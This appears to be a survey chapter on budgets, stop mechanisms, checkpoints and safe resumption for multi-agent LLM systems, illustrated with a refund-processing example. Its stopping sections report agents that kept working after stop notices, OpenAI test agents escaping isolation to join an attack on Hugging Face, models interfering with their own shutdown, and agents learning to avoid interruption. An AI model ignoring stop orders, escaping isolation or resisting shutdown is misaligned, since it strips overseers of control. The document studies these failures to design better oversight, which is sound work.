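With contracts, token use fell by 90%, but the agents solved five fewer of the 70 problems. Ye and Tan report that the drop in success was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.13), but 70 problems are too few to rule out a large loss. The result is compatible with a change in success rate from a loss of about 16 percentage points to a gain of about 2.

The experiment also can't show how much of the saving came from the token limit. The agents with a contract were allowed half as many rounds and had different prompts. They averaged 3,461 tokens with a standard deviation of about 3,200, so few of their runs can have come near the 50,000-token limit. The lower limit on rounds and the budget information in the prompts probably accounted for most of the saving.

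In another experiment, three agents researched, analysed and reported on 50 topics, sharing a budget of 100,000 tokens per topic. Ye and Tan report zero violations of the conservation rule, but this covers only the budgets the orchestrator handed out. One agent with a 40,000-token budget used 56,000 tokens before the software halted it. If the other two had been given the remaining 60,000 tokens and used them all, the run would have reached 116,000.

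The overrun was possible because the software checks usage only between actions. It can still refuse to start a run. When Khan compared it with the reservation software, both refused all 30 test runs before making any model call. The comparison does not show how either handles a run already under way.

Ye and Tan also tested a model on 50 logic puzzles in three modes. The fastest mode, with no extended reasoning and a 30-second limit, solved 70%. The slowest, with moderate reasoning and a 90-second limit, solved 86%. However, 26% of the fast runs and 10% of the slow runs timed out. If all of these counted as failures, both modes gave wrong answers on 4% of the puzzles, and the difference in their scores came entirely from timeouts.

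### Checking the division before a run

A program can check a planned division before any agent starts. The coding system in *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (Talluri, Anne and colleagues, 2026) examines the code it has to change and chooses a suitable arrangement of agents. Before the first model call, it goes through the plan once and rejects divisions that break the conservation rule for any of a budget's six limits.

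The paper's proof uses the same induction. It first counts only the subagents' budgets, which bounds the total by *B*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>A</sub>, so the paper then adds the parent's own use to the rule. Its illustration of a valid division seems to leave out the parent's use.

| Limit | Orchestrator's budget | Three subagents together | Left for the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 30 | 30 | 0 |
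| Tool calls | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Tokens | 500,000 | 160,000 | 340,000 |
| Seconds | 300 | 210 | 90 |
| Retries | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Handoffs | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The subagents' budgets fit, but the orchestrator has 340,000 tokens and no steps, so under the full rule it couldn't make a single model call. A parent's actual use is also unknown before the run, so the check needs an upper limit on it.

Talluri and colleagues make three assumptions: each tool call uses a fixed amount of the budget, every search ends after a limited number of levels, and an agent always chooses from a finite set of actions. The first is unrealistic for calls to a language model. If the amount varies randomly, their guarantee covers only average use, and single runs can exceed the budget. They give a formula for an upper limit on the chance of a large overrun, but the limit is weak for small budgets. With their smallest budget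 (10,000 tokens over five steps) and their figure of up to 6,000 tokens per step, the chance of using at least twice the budget could be as high as 33% under this formula.

The proof also assumes that the software keeps each agent within its own budget. But the published procedure only checks before each step whether the agent has already reached a limit, and doesn't reserve budget for the next call.

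Checking in advance is still useful because it catches impossible plans with very little work. It can't cover subagents that nobody planned, so the runtime has to apply the same rule whenever an agent starts another one. The paper's tests used simulated coding tasks and mainly measured how well the system chose arrangements and how fast it ran, so they provide little evidence about whether agents exceed their budgets in practice.

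### Dividing by benefit

The conservation rule limits the total budget but doesn't determine each agent's share. Equal shares waste tokens if more tokens would barely improve one agent's results but would help another's. A better division gives each additional token to the agent whose results would improve most.

Suppose two workers share 40,000 tokens, and their contributions to the quality of the result simply add up. With *x* and *y* in thousands of tokens, the contributions are

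- slow worker: 0.6 (1 − e<sup>−*x*/20</sup>)
- quick worker: 0.4 (1 − e<sup>−*y*/10</sup>)

The slow worker can contribute more in the end, but the quick one gains more from its first tokens. Each worker's marginal benefit is what it gains from a little more budget, which is the slope of its curve. At the best division, the marginal benefits are equal, since otherwise moving tokens from one worker to the other would raise the total:

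0.03 e<sup>−*x*/20</sup> = 0.04 e<sup>−*y*/10</sup>

Together with *x* + *y* = 40, this gives about 24,750 tokens for the slow worker and 15,250 for the quick one. The total quality is 0.739, compared with 0.725 for equal shares. The gain is small because both curves are already flattening at 20,000 tokens.

*ZEBRA* (Hamri and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) uses this method to divide money among the stages of a job. A language model estimates how many tokens each stage needs to reach about 50% and 90% of its potential. A program turns these estimates into curves like those above and finds the division that gives the stages equal marginal benefits. A second version multiplies the stages' contributions instead of adding them, which suits jobs where one poor stage can spoil the result.

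Both versions were tested on 150 programming tasks with four stages: planning, splitting the task, writing the code, and reviewing and revising it. The table shows what share of the unlimited runs' quality each method kept.

| Who divides the budget | At 50% of normal spending | At 80% of normal spending |
|---|---|---|
| ZEBRA, adding | 92.0% | 98.1% |
| ZEBRA, multiplying | 94.4% | 97.5% |
| A language model, directly | 88.1% | 94.3% |

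ZEBRA's advantage came from medium and hard tasks. On easy ones, the methods did about equally well at both budgets. Part of the advantage came from using more of the money. At half of normal spending, ZEBRA left 20% of the budget unused, while the model's own divisions left 30%, mostly in stages that couldn't spend their share.

Hamri and Talgam-Cohen also tested a much simpler method, which measures what each stage costs in unlimited runs and divides the budget in the same proportions. At half of normal spending, it kept about 92.6% of the quality, slightly more than the adding version of ZEBRA and slightly less than the multiplying one. A team that runs the same job every day already has these measurements, so ZEBRA is more useful for new kinds of job.

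The figures also leave out the cost of estimating the curves, which was about a third of the budget at the lower spending level. When this cost came out of the same budget, ZEBRA still beat the model's own divisions at 80% of normal spending. At 50%, on question-answering tasks, its lead was no longer statistically significant. The programming tasks cost only about one cent each, so the cost of estimation would matter less for larger jobs.

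### Agents that know their budget

To decide how to use its share of the budget, an agent needs some idea of how much work remains. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded complete runs by five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, on puzzles, searches, software repair and warehouse management. They then showed each model its own run up to a given turn and asked how much more it would need. The model could answer with a range or declare the task impossible.

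In every combination of model and task, the models' estimates were too low more often than too high. The models were also slow to predict failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted that success was possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

If the runtime had stopped each run when the model first labeled the task impossible, it would have saved 28–64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, but lowered overall success by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. These figures are calculated from recorded runs and seem to leave out the tokens used in querying the model at every turn.

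Training can improve how agents use a budget. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (October 2026), Lamb, Golinski and colleagues told agents their total and remaining budget at every turn. The agents used two small Qwen3.5 models and worked mostly on everyday tasks in simulated apps. Without further training, the budget information helped little. With a budget of 36 steps, the larger model successfully completed only 37% of tasks within budget, and the smaller one 19%.

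The researchers then trained the models with different rewards. One reward gave 1 point for a success within budget and 0 for anything else, so an agent that expected to fail had no incentive to stay within budget. Another gave −1 for any run over budget, which made failing within budget better than exceeding it. This penalty generally produced the best compliance but fewer successes within budget. On average, it trailed the best method at each budget by 6.0 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for the first reward. The researchers suggest that the penalty makes agents hesitate near the limit.

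Under the more successful rewards, agents adapted to limits they hadn't seen in training. They made about 1.9 tool calls per step when they had 10 steps, and 1.5 to 1.6 when they had 32. But no method achieved perfect compliance in every setting, and Lamb and colleagues conclude that a strict budget still needs a cutoff. Each agent managed only one kind of resource at a time.

### What to cut when money is short

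A smaller budget would also change the best division between the two workers who share 40,000 tokens. The slow worker gets 62% of 40,000 tokens, but only 28% of 5,000. Below about 2,900 tokens it gets nothing, because even its first token would add less than another token for the quick worker. If the slow worker's job is checking, dividing a shrinking budget by benefit therefore cuts the checks first.

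ZEBRA behaved similarly. On easy tasks, it gave reviewing and revising 30–45% of the budget at half of normal spending. At 30% of normal spending, that share fell to 19.3% in the multiplying version and 10.7% in the adding version. This reduction was reasonable for easy programming tasks, and the adding version still scored higher than the language model's divisions, which kept the share near 47%. But the curves measure average quality, and a check that stops one wrong payment in a thousand adds almost nothing to the average, even though that payment may cost more than all the tokens saved.

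Checking also suffers because it usually comes last. In *VerifierBench* (2026), agents wrote programs to check other agents' work, and used the same budget to explore the task and test their programs. Most high-effort runs on two task types used up that budget. Eight of the finished programs had never accepted a correct solution in the agents' own tests, and they later rejected all 72 cases they should have accepted. Lack of budget left some checks unresolved, but it was not the only cause of these failures.

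The shop can prevent this by giving the checker a separate budget at the start, as worker 4 has in the example. If the total falls from 100,000 to 60,000 tokens, the shop can leave the orchestrator's 10,000 and the reserve of 10,000 unchanged, which leaves 40,000 for research and checking. It can then give 30,000 to research on fewer questions and 10,000 to checking, keeping the original ratio of three to one. The report covers less, but the checker can examine it as thoroughly as before.

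Checks by ordinary code should be cut last, because they use no tokens. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested a program that examines an agent's commands before they run. Among 9,930 commands, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. Two of its simplest checks, for correct syntax and for whether the requested program exists, caught half of all errors with no false alarms. In the refund system, comparing a payment with its approval also uses no tokens.

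When checking requires a model, choosing the checks carefully helps. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) compares ways of checking practice tasks for web agents. One round of targeted checks raised the share of feasible tasks from 70.4% to 87.4%, using nearly the same number of tokens as a single model checking everything. To stay within that budget, the round left out optional second checks of minor problems.

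## How running agents are stopped

Budgets halt agents that spend too much, but the shop may also need to stop agents that are well within their limits. Suppose an employee notices that, since a prompt change, the policy agent has been approving refunds for damage reported months too late. The amounts are right and the approvals are valid, so no check blocks the payments, and the employee orders a stop.

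In one open case, the payment agent has just asked the payment service to send 40 dollars. The message-writing agent has scheduled an email to the customer for 5 p.m., and the policy agent has started a subagent to search old cases.

### A stop command, step by step

| Step | What the runtime does | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Block new actions | Refuses all new model calls, tool calls and subagents | Some agents start new work while others are stopping |
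| 2. Notify every agent | Tells each agent's program to end, including the policy agent's subagent | A forgotten subagent keeps running |
| 3. Deal with actions already sent | Cancels the email and asks the payment service whether the money has moved | The customer receives a wrong email, or a payment the shop hasn't recorded |
| 4. Withdraw credentials | Cancels the agents' keys to the payment service, database and email account | A copy of the program on another server can still pay |
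| 5. Confirm the halt | Checks that every program has ended and that the outside services show no new activity | The shop believes a report that is wrong |

The block has to be in place before the runtime ends any agent, or the orchestrator might start a replacement. Checking for the block and releasing a call must also happen as one step, as with shared budgets, or a payment could still go out if the block is set between the two.

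The runtime needs a list of all agents so that it can notify each one. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for overseeing large networks of agents, recommends tracking every process that an agent starts or delegates. The runtime should contact each agent directly, because a stuck orchestrator would not pass on an order to stop.

The runtime can't recall the payment request, so it has to check what happened to it. It needs its own keys to do this, and having them also lets the shop withdraw the agents' keys immediately instead of waiting for step 4.

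Keys that expire unless the runtime renews them would limit agents the runtime can't reach. If a key lasts 60 seconds, an agent that loses contact with the runtime can't make new payments after a minute, even if nobody knows where it is running. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes proposals to apply the same idea to computer chips, which would stop working without periodic authorization.

The runtime must also check who sent the stop command. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights to a stranger. The stranger had only changed his display name to match the owner's.

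### Where a system can be halted

If someone had turned off the model just after it requested the payment, the payment could still have gone through and the email would still have gone out at 5 p.m., because ordinary programs carry out both. Perez lists six places where someone can halt such a system.

| Place | Effect of a halt | What it leaves | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | No new instructions | Instructions already issued | Model provider |
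| Connections to tools | The agent loses a tool | The program may retry or use another tool | Business using the agent |
| The program's server | The program stops | Someone can restart it elsewhere | That business or a cloud company |
| The model's servers | The model stops answering | The program and its earlier tool calls | Model provider |
| The processors | Withholding access stops computation | Export controls cover buying chips, not running them | Chip maker or regulator |
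| The power supply | The equipment shuts down | Effects elsewhere, and possibly damaged logs | Utility or data centre |

Stopping an agent in any of these ways does not reverse a completed payment. The refund shop controls its tool connections and perhaps its server, so it should build its own stop mechanism there.

Perez says the list is incomplete and gives an example from July 2026. About 1,200 OpenAI agents in a security test were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they communicated through a shared store of software components. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face ended the attack before anyone knew who was behind it, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face could defend its systems but couldn't shut down agents it hadn't identified. Someone could also have intervened in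 the channel between the agents.

### How often harmful systems are stopped

Perez also examined 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Two language models from different companies classified each case independently. Perez settled their disagreements using rules fixed in advance and judged the hard cases himself. He excluded 187 cases in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

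Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these cases (80%). Only 32 of the 241 stops came from a technical cutoff inside the system. The others came from regulators, courts, platforms or cloud providers, and companies that withdrew products.

In 340 of the cases where nothing stopped the system, a way to stop it existed but was not used. In another 632, a way to stop it could have existed but did not. Perez judged that legal authority was missing in 506 of those 632 cases and technology in the other 126. But for systems that acted with little supervision, technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. Of those 30 cases, 23 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so the figures are weak evidence about groups of language-model agents.

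The 80% figure also isn't the failure rate of stop mechanisms, because the database collects harms and a stop that prevents one is less likely to appear in it. Perez didn't count withdrawing a system as a stop if the harm was already complete.

The classifications are uncertain too. In 80% of cases, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system (Cohen's kappa 0.46), and in 60% they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible (0.32). Perez rechecked 24 mostly difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed the classification of five. The split between legal and technical gaps depends heavily on his decision to classify harms from deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps.

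### What the law requires

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies. Seven contain binding requirements to stop a system or service, or to make stopping possible: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean laws and one Vietnamese law. The share is low partly because he included thirteen US state laws on companion chatbots, as well as voluntary standards and company policies that couldn't be binding.

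Of the seven laws, only the EU law, the Vietnamese law and one of the Korean laws provide for stopping a system in operation. The others mostly allow a service to be suspended or its use restricted. The EU law requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that brings them to a halt "in a safe state". It doesn't define a safe state, and Perez argues that it also doesn't specify who may order a halt or on what evidence.

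No law in his survey covers the servers, processors or power supply, or provides for halting a system in several places at once. He recommends requiring everyone who controls one of these places to maintain the ability to stop the system, under a plan agreed before deployment. The refund shop could put similar duties into its contracts with its cloud and payment companies.

### Asking an agent to stop

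A stop command can be a request that the agent reads or a halt that the runtime imposes. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) compared the two. The agents had to check a server's disk space, memory, load and busiest programs. After their first or second command, they received a notice that the operation had been halted and that they should issue no further commands. The notice appeared either in a command's output or as a message in the conversation.

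| Method | Models | Runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Notice in command output | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 20 |
| Notice in conversation | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 20 |
| Notice in command output, later test | GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 20 |
| Notice in command output, later test | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 of 20 |
| Request, simulated task | Six models | 28 of 120 |
| Halt by the runtime, same simulated task | Six models | 120 of 120 |

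In the first two tests, the agents always mentioned the notice when it was in the conversation and never when it was in the command output. Either way, they ran about 2.5 more commands on average, essentially the rest of the task. Making a request more visible may therefore not be enough to make an agent obey it.

In the last test, the runtime searched every tool result for the notice and ended the agent's loop when it found it. This method stops agents by design, so its perfect score mainly shows that the software worked with all six models. It caused no false stops in 60 runs without a notice. When the same notice was only a request, Gemini stopped in all 20 runs, but each of the other five models stopped in at most 5 of 20. The agents took 195 more actions after these requests.

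Requests worked better before a task had begun. When a notice at login told agents to stay out, four models obeyed in 66 of 80 runs (82.5%). A fifth model, Llama 3.3, usually failed to register the notice.

The samples are small, the tasks were harmless and most of the models are now old. Newer models, or agents explicitly told to obey such notices, might do better. Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026, *ForesightSafety-SAGE*) tested 12 agents in simulated tasks, and failing to respond to an interruption was among the less frequent of 16 types of unsafe behaviour. Some models have interfered with their own shutdown in experiments, but Perez found only two real incidents in which a system resisted being stopped.

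Models differ in how they respond to requests to stop, which is enough reason not to rely on requests. A team that changes its model could lose a stop mechanism that used to work. Requests are still useful for getting a summary of the agent's unfinished work. After blocking all tools, the runtime can allow the agent one last model call to write the summary, then end the program whether or not the agent replies.

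Munirathinam's runtime halt reacts to a piece of text, so anyone who can insert that text into a tool result can stop the agent. The halt also acts only after a tool returns a result, which is too late to prevent a payment already under way.

### Learning to avoid interruptions

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied how interruptions affect what an agent learns. An agent that learns from rewards may lose a reward whenever someone interrupts it, and could therefore learn to avoid interruptions or disable the stop button. It could also learn to seek interruptions if they helped it. Orseau and Armstrong proved that some learning methods avoid this problem. With these methods, an agent that still gets enough chances to explore eventually learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it.

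Two standard methods show the difference. Both estimate the value *Q* of taking an action in a given situation, and update it towards a target:

- Q-learning: *r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*)
- Sarsa: *r* + *γ* *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ the next situation and *γ* the weight on future rewards. Q-learning uses the best action *a* available in the next situation, while Sarsa uses the action *a*′ that the agent actually takes. Forcing the agent to take a poor action therefore lowers Sarsa's target but not Q-learning's. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

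This doesn't settle the matter for the refund system. The proof assumes that the operator can override the agent's action, and concerns what the agent learns from the interruption. Munirathinam's agents read a request and continued with their task; they weren't learning from past interruptions. The proof also covers only a single agent, so it doesn't address forgotten subagents, scheduled emails or an orchestrator that replaces whatever the runtime stops. It is more relevant to training, where agents might learn to avoid being halted if developers include halted runs and give them no reward.

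### When stopping does harm

Stopping one agent can cause trouble for the others. If the runtime stops the records agent while that agent has an order locked, every agent that needs the order has to wait. If the runtime stops only the policy agent, an orchestrator with instructions to finish every case might decide on refunds itself.

Perez compares stopping running agents to shutting down a chemical plant. A sudden shutdown can release the heat, pressure or toxic material that the running process keeps under control, so operators shut the plant down in a fixed order. Railways have a similar problem because stopping one train affects the trains around it. Machinery standards distinguish between cutting a machine's power immediately and bringing it to a controlled stop before cutting the power.

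The runtime can also choose a milder response than ending every program.

| Response | What the runtime does | When it suits the refund system | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Limits payments or calls per minute | Refunds rise suddenly for no known reason | Harm continues at a lower rate |
| Pause | Lets current calls finish but starts no new ones | Someone needs to check recent approvals | Customers wait, and information becomes outdated |
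| Isolate | Cuts off one agent's tools and messages | One agent seems faulty | Other agents wait for it or work around it |
| Terminate | Ends the programs and withdraws their keys | Someone has stolen a payment key | Work is left unfinished |

Slowing an agent down can greatly reduce the damage it does while people investigate. Suppose a fault makes an agent issue ten wrong 40-dollar refunds a minute, losing 6,000 dollars in 15 minutes. A limit of one refund a minute would reduce the loss to 600 dollars. A shop with 400 refunds spread evenly over a day handles only about one every four minutes, so the limit would rarely delay ordinary customers.

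The runtime has to enforce this limit as well. When Munirathinam used a login notice to ask agents to slow down, the average number of commands changed by no more than 0.15. But the task often needed only one command, so the agents had little room to slow down.

Tomašev and colleagues propose automatic, graded "circuit breakers" for large markets in which agents trade services. Possible triggers include a sudden rise in transactions or one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources. Responses could range from raising fees or limiting rates for particular agents to pausing all non-essential activity. Full activity would resume only after someone had identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. The proposal includes no experiments, so suitable thresholds are unknown.

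Tomašev and colleagues also want to let some automated systems stop agents, because people may react too slowly. Perez focuses more on who may order a stop, on what evidence, and how those affected can challenge it. The shop can combine the two approaches by letting software slow or pause payments automatically and requiring an employee to approve a longer shutdown.

The employee who noticed the late refunds may not have needed to stop everything. The shop could have isolated the policy agent, paused every payment that depended on its approvals, and let the message-writing agent finish its emails about refunds already paid.

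## How paused agents are resumed without repeating or losing work

The shop can resume the paused cases once it has fixed the policy agent. To resume them safely, the runtime needs a record of what each agent has already done, but a crash can leave that record incomplete. Suppose the payment agent is refunding 40 dollars on order 4417 under approval 881.

1. The runtime saves a checkpoint, a record of the run's state from which it can continue later. The checkpoint shows the refund as approved but not paid.
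2. The payment agent calls the payment service, which sends the customer 40 dollars.
3. The server crashes before the runtime can save the result.
4. The runtime restarts the agent from the checkpoint. The agent finds an approved, unpaid refund and pays another 40 dollars.

Saving "paid" before the call would cause the opposite error. If the server crashed between the two steps, the customer would get nothing. Neither order is safe, because the runtime and the payment service keep separate records, and the server can crash after one changes but before the other does.

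The usual solution is an operation key, a unique label for one intended action. The runtime creates a key such as "refund-881" and saves it before the first call. The payment service stores the key with the payment. When the restarted agent repeats the request with the same key, the service finds the earlier payment and returns its confirmation number without paying again.

The key has to stay the same across attempts, so the runtime should derive it from the approval instead of having the model generate one for each call. The payment service also has to honour the key and keep it longer than any pause. If it deletes keys after a day, resuming a case after a weekend can still cause a second payment. If the service doesn't accept keys, the runtime can search the payment history before trying again, but a first request still in transit won't appear there yet.

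### What a checkpoint has to contain

| Content | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Messages and tool results | Agents repeat searches and questions |
| Task state, such as finished steps and approvals | The orchestrator starts a finished step again |
| Files | An agent relies on a report that no longer exists |
| Pending actions and their keys | A scheduled email goes out twice or never |
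| Remaining budget | An agent spends the same money twice |

The runtime should record spending in a ledger that it never rolls back. Otherwise, if the policy agent had 12 cents left at the checkpoint and spent 5 cents before the crash, restoring the old balance would let it spend 17 cents in total. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) uses such a ledger to count attempted actions, so that returning to an earlier state doesn't reset the count.

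When several agents work together, their checkpoints must also be consistent with one another. Suppose the runtime saves the orchestrator's state before it sends a payment request, and the payment agent's state after it has received the request and paid. If the runtime restores both, the orchestrator has no record of the request and sends it again. To prevent this, a consistent set of checkpoints must record the sending of every message it records as received. Some messages may have been sent but not yet received, and the checkpoints must include these messages or they will be lost.

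In 1985, the computer scientists K. Mani Chandy and Leslie Lamport published an algorithm that uses a special message, called a marker, to take a consistent snapshot of a system while it keeps running.

1. One agent saves its own state and sends a marker to every agent it can message, before it sends anything else.
2. When another agent receives its first marker, it immediately saves its own state and sends markers in the same way.
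3. After saving its state, each agent also saves the messages that arrive from every other agent until that agent's marker arrives. These messages were in transit when the snapshot was taken.

The algorithm assumes that messages from one agent to another arrive in the order they were sent. Suppose the orchestrator saves its state, sends its marker, and then sends a payment request. The marker arrives first, so the payment agent saves its own state before it receives the request. The snapshot therefore can't show the request as received but not sent. Because the agents save their states at slightly different moments, the snapshot may describe a situation that never existed at any one instant. But the system could have reached that situation, so it is safe to continue from.

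A runtime that relays every message can use a simpler method. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that waits for an agent's current tool calls to finish, blocks new ones and then saves everything together in a snapshot. However, one slow call delays the snapshot.

### Six properties of a safe resume

Developers usually leave checkpointing to the framework they build their agents with. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) lists six properties a framework should have when it resumes a run.

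| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Prefix continuation | The run continues from the last recorded state, not from its starting values |
| Effect exactly-once | No pause, crash or resume makes an outside action happen twice |
| Fork determinism | If someone returns to a saved decision and answers differently, the new branch follows the new answer |
| Checkpoint validity | The framework rejects invalid state with an error instead of saving it |
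| Consume-once | Only one resume can use an approval, and a repeated delivery of it has no effect |
| Recovery determinism | Identical records always lead to the same choice of what to skip and what to repeat |

A framework that refused every resume would satisfy all six, so Khan also requires that runs eventually finish.

Fork determinism and consume-once can conflict. Suppose an employee approves a refund and a second, identical "yes" arrives. The framework should ignore the second message if a network fault duplicated the first, but act on it if the employee deliberately started a second branch from the same point. The second message looks the same in both cases, so any fixed rule gets one of them wrong, and random guessing is wrong at least half the time in one of them. Each resume request therefore needs a label that marks it as a repeat or a new branch.

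### Tests of five frameworks

Khan tested framework versions current in July 2026, mostly with short scripts in place of language models. In a typical test, one step performs an action that must not happen twice and another waits for a person's approval. The test then crashes the program or delivers the approval again, while a ledger outside the framework counts how many times the action happens.

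| Framework | Result |
|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Repeated recorded work after a crash, though not after a pause for approval. It also ignored changed answers and saved invalid state without an error |
| CrewAI 1.15.2 | Repeated completed steps |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | Passed with one way of pausing. With another, it repeated earlier work, as its documentation warns |
| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | Could not resume after a crash in the middle of a step |
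| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5 | Passed the tests of three properties and rejected altered state with an error |

According to LangGraph's documentation, the framework stores the results of successful steps so that a resumed run doesn't repeat them. Khan killed a two-task run after each of the five points where LangGraph saved data. In the four cases where the run was still unfinished, resuming it repeated completed work.

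CrewAI's documentation likewise describes resuming "without re-running completed work", but the first step ran twice. CrewAI had rebuilt the run's state from its starting values, so the final total was correct and the duplicate appeared only in the outside ledger. If that step had been a refund, the customer would have received it twice while the system's own records looked correct.

Khan also ran the changed-answer test on LangGraph with two Claude models. After the agent had carried out an approved action, Khan returned to the saved approval and gave a different decision. In all 80 runs, the agent carried out the first decision again. A better model wouldn't help, because LangGraph never passes on the new answer.

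Simultaneous resumes caused the most duplicates. This can happen if an employee clicks "approve" twice and two servers each resume the same refund. LangGraph ignored a second approval that arrived after the run had finished, but when two programs resumed a paused run at the same moment, the action happened twice in all ten trials. Khan then repeated the test with 2 to 16 programs and small differences in their starting times. Over 400 trials, the action happened 2,628 times instead of 400. When sixteen programs started together, all sixteen carried it out every time.

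The duplicates occur because LangGraph doesn't reliably record an approval as used until the approved step has finished. In trials with a two-second step, all four programs acted every time, even when they started up to a second apart. A step that waits for a language model would leave similar time for duplicates.

Older kinds of workflow software handle some of this better. DBOS 2.27.0, a library that helps programs survive crashes, passed every test Khan ran on it, but took 2.9 to 5.0 times as long as LangGraph to act on an approval. Temporal, another such system, may run an external action more than once and relies on the developer to supply an operation key.

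### The repair and its proofs

Khan's repair is a package called REMIT that sits between LangGraph and the database holding its checkpoints. To stop duplicates from simultaneous resumes, it makes each program claim the approval in the database, which accepts only one claim. In an early version, programs made the claim when LangGraph saved the person's answer, so a program whose claim was rejected received an error only after it had carried out the action. In the current version, programs make the claim when LangGraph loads the paused run, before the approved step starts. With this change, the action happened once in every trial, including ten trials on each of two databases and ten with programs on two different machines.

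This protection is off by default because LangGraph uses the same operation to load a run whether it is being resumed or inspected. With the protection on, an employee who only looks at a paused refund uses up its approval, unless the developer has marked the request as an inspection. REMIT can also make LangGraph follow changed answers and reject invalid state. Khan does not report fixing repeated work after a crash, so payments still need operation keys.

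Khan proved that an idealized resume procedure has all six properties for any number of steps. But the proof treats the use of an approval as one indivisible step, so it can't represent two programs using the same approval at once. Khan checked that case in a separate model, but only up to a limited size. REMIT has a computer-checked proof for the function that decides which tasks to skip after a crash, but not for the whole package or the Python code that connects it to LangGraph. None of these proofs applies to the five frameworks, and the tests can't show how often the faults occur in everyday use.

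### Three ways to undo work

Sometimes the last recorded state is faulty, for example because an agent has overwritten the wrong files. The runtime then has to undo work before the agent continues.

| Method | Example | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Restore saved files and running programs | Undo an agent's edits to a report | Covers only what the runtime controls |
| Run a compensating action, which reverses an earlier one | Put a deleted row back into a database | The outside service must allow it, and someone may already have used the changed data |
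| Branch from a saved state | Try two ways of analysing refunds | Each branch may repeat the same outside action |

Planarian, which Guo and colleagues built, combines all three. It runs the agent's local tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose files and running programs it can save. Requests to outside services pass through a separate program that prepares a way to reverse each one. Before an agent changes a database row, for instance, this program stores the old values. To return to an earlier state, Planarian reverses the outside changes, starting with the latest, and then restores the sandbox.

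Planarian saves only what has changed, mostly while the agent is waiting for the model. Guo and colleagues replayed recorded runs to measure how much this slowed the agents. Saving the state after every tool call added 1% to the completion time of nine system-administration tasks, compared with 20% for a method that saved everything each time. On 50 tasks that also involved a database, saving and restoring added 3%.

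Returning to earlier states also helped agents find better solutions. An agent that could do this scored 15 times as high in a Mario game as one without Planarian, and 1.4 times as high in two other games. Part of this gain had another cause, since agents also scored higher when Planarian saved states but didn't let them go back. Guo and colleagues suggest that saving may change the timing of the game.

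Planarian's compensating actions work only for databases so far, and they assume that nobody else is changing the same data. If another employee has corrected a row in the meantime, restoring the old values could erase the correction. Planarian rejects any outside request that it can't reverse, so in the refund system it would block the confirmation email. A branch can use an outside service only if that service supports separate branches.

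*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent decide when to return to an earlier checkpoint and which one to use. The agent writes a note about what went wrong, and the software then restores the files and the agent's context from that checkpoint and adds the note. On 82 engineering tasks, this raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. Removing any one part of the method eliminated most or all of the gain.

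| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Agent never goes back | 62.2% |
| Full method | 87.8% |
| Restores the context but not the files | 43.9% |
| Restores the files but not the context | 65.9% |
| Restores both but adds no note | 51.2% |

Restoring only the agent's context was worse than never rolling back, probably because the context no longer matched the agent's files. Without the note, the agent could repeat its mistake.

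Returning an agent to an earlier point in its work can be better than letting it continue or restarting it from the beginning. In one task, an agent had to repair a software library and catalogue some image files, including six deliberately damaged ones that had to stay unchanged. The agent ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. An agent that continued from there couldn't recreate them exactly, while one that started over kept losing its finished repairs and still failed after 26 restarts. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment before it ran the catalogue program, kept the repairs and completed the task.

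Zhuang and colleagues built their tasks around operations that are hard to reverse, which favours a method that can go back. The success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks by other researchers, rose only from 78.7% to 83.1%, a gain of four tasks.

### What no checkpoint can undo

AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's workspace, so it can't undo network requests or calls to outside services. Restoring an earlier state can make such actions more dangerous, because it removes the agent's record of them.

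*When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that buys one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, gets approval for one purchase and authorizes payment to a supplier. It then returns to the checkpoint to compare another supplier. The restored workspace has no record of the approval or the payment, so the agent may ask for approval again or pay the second supplier too.

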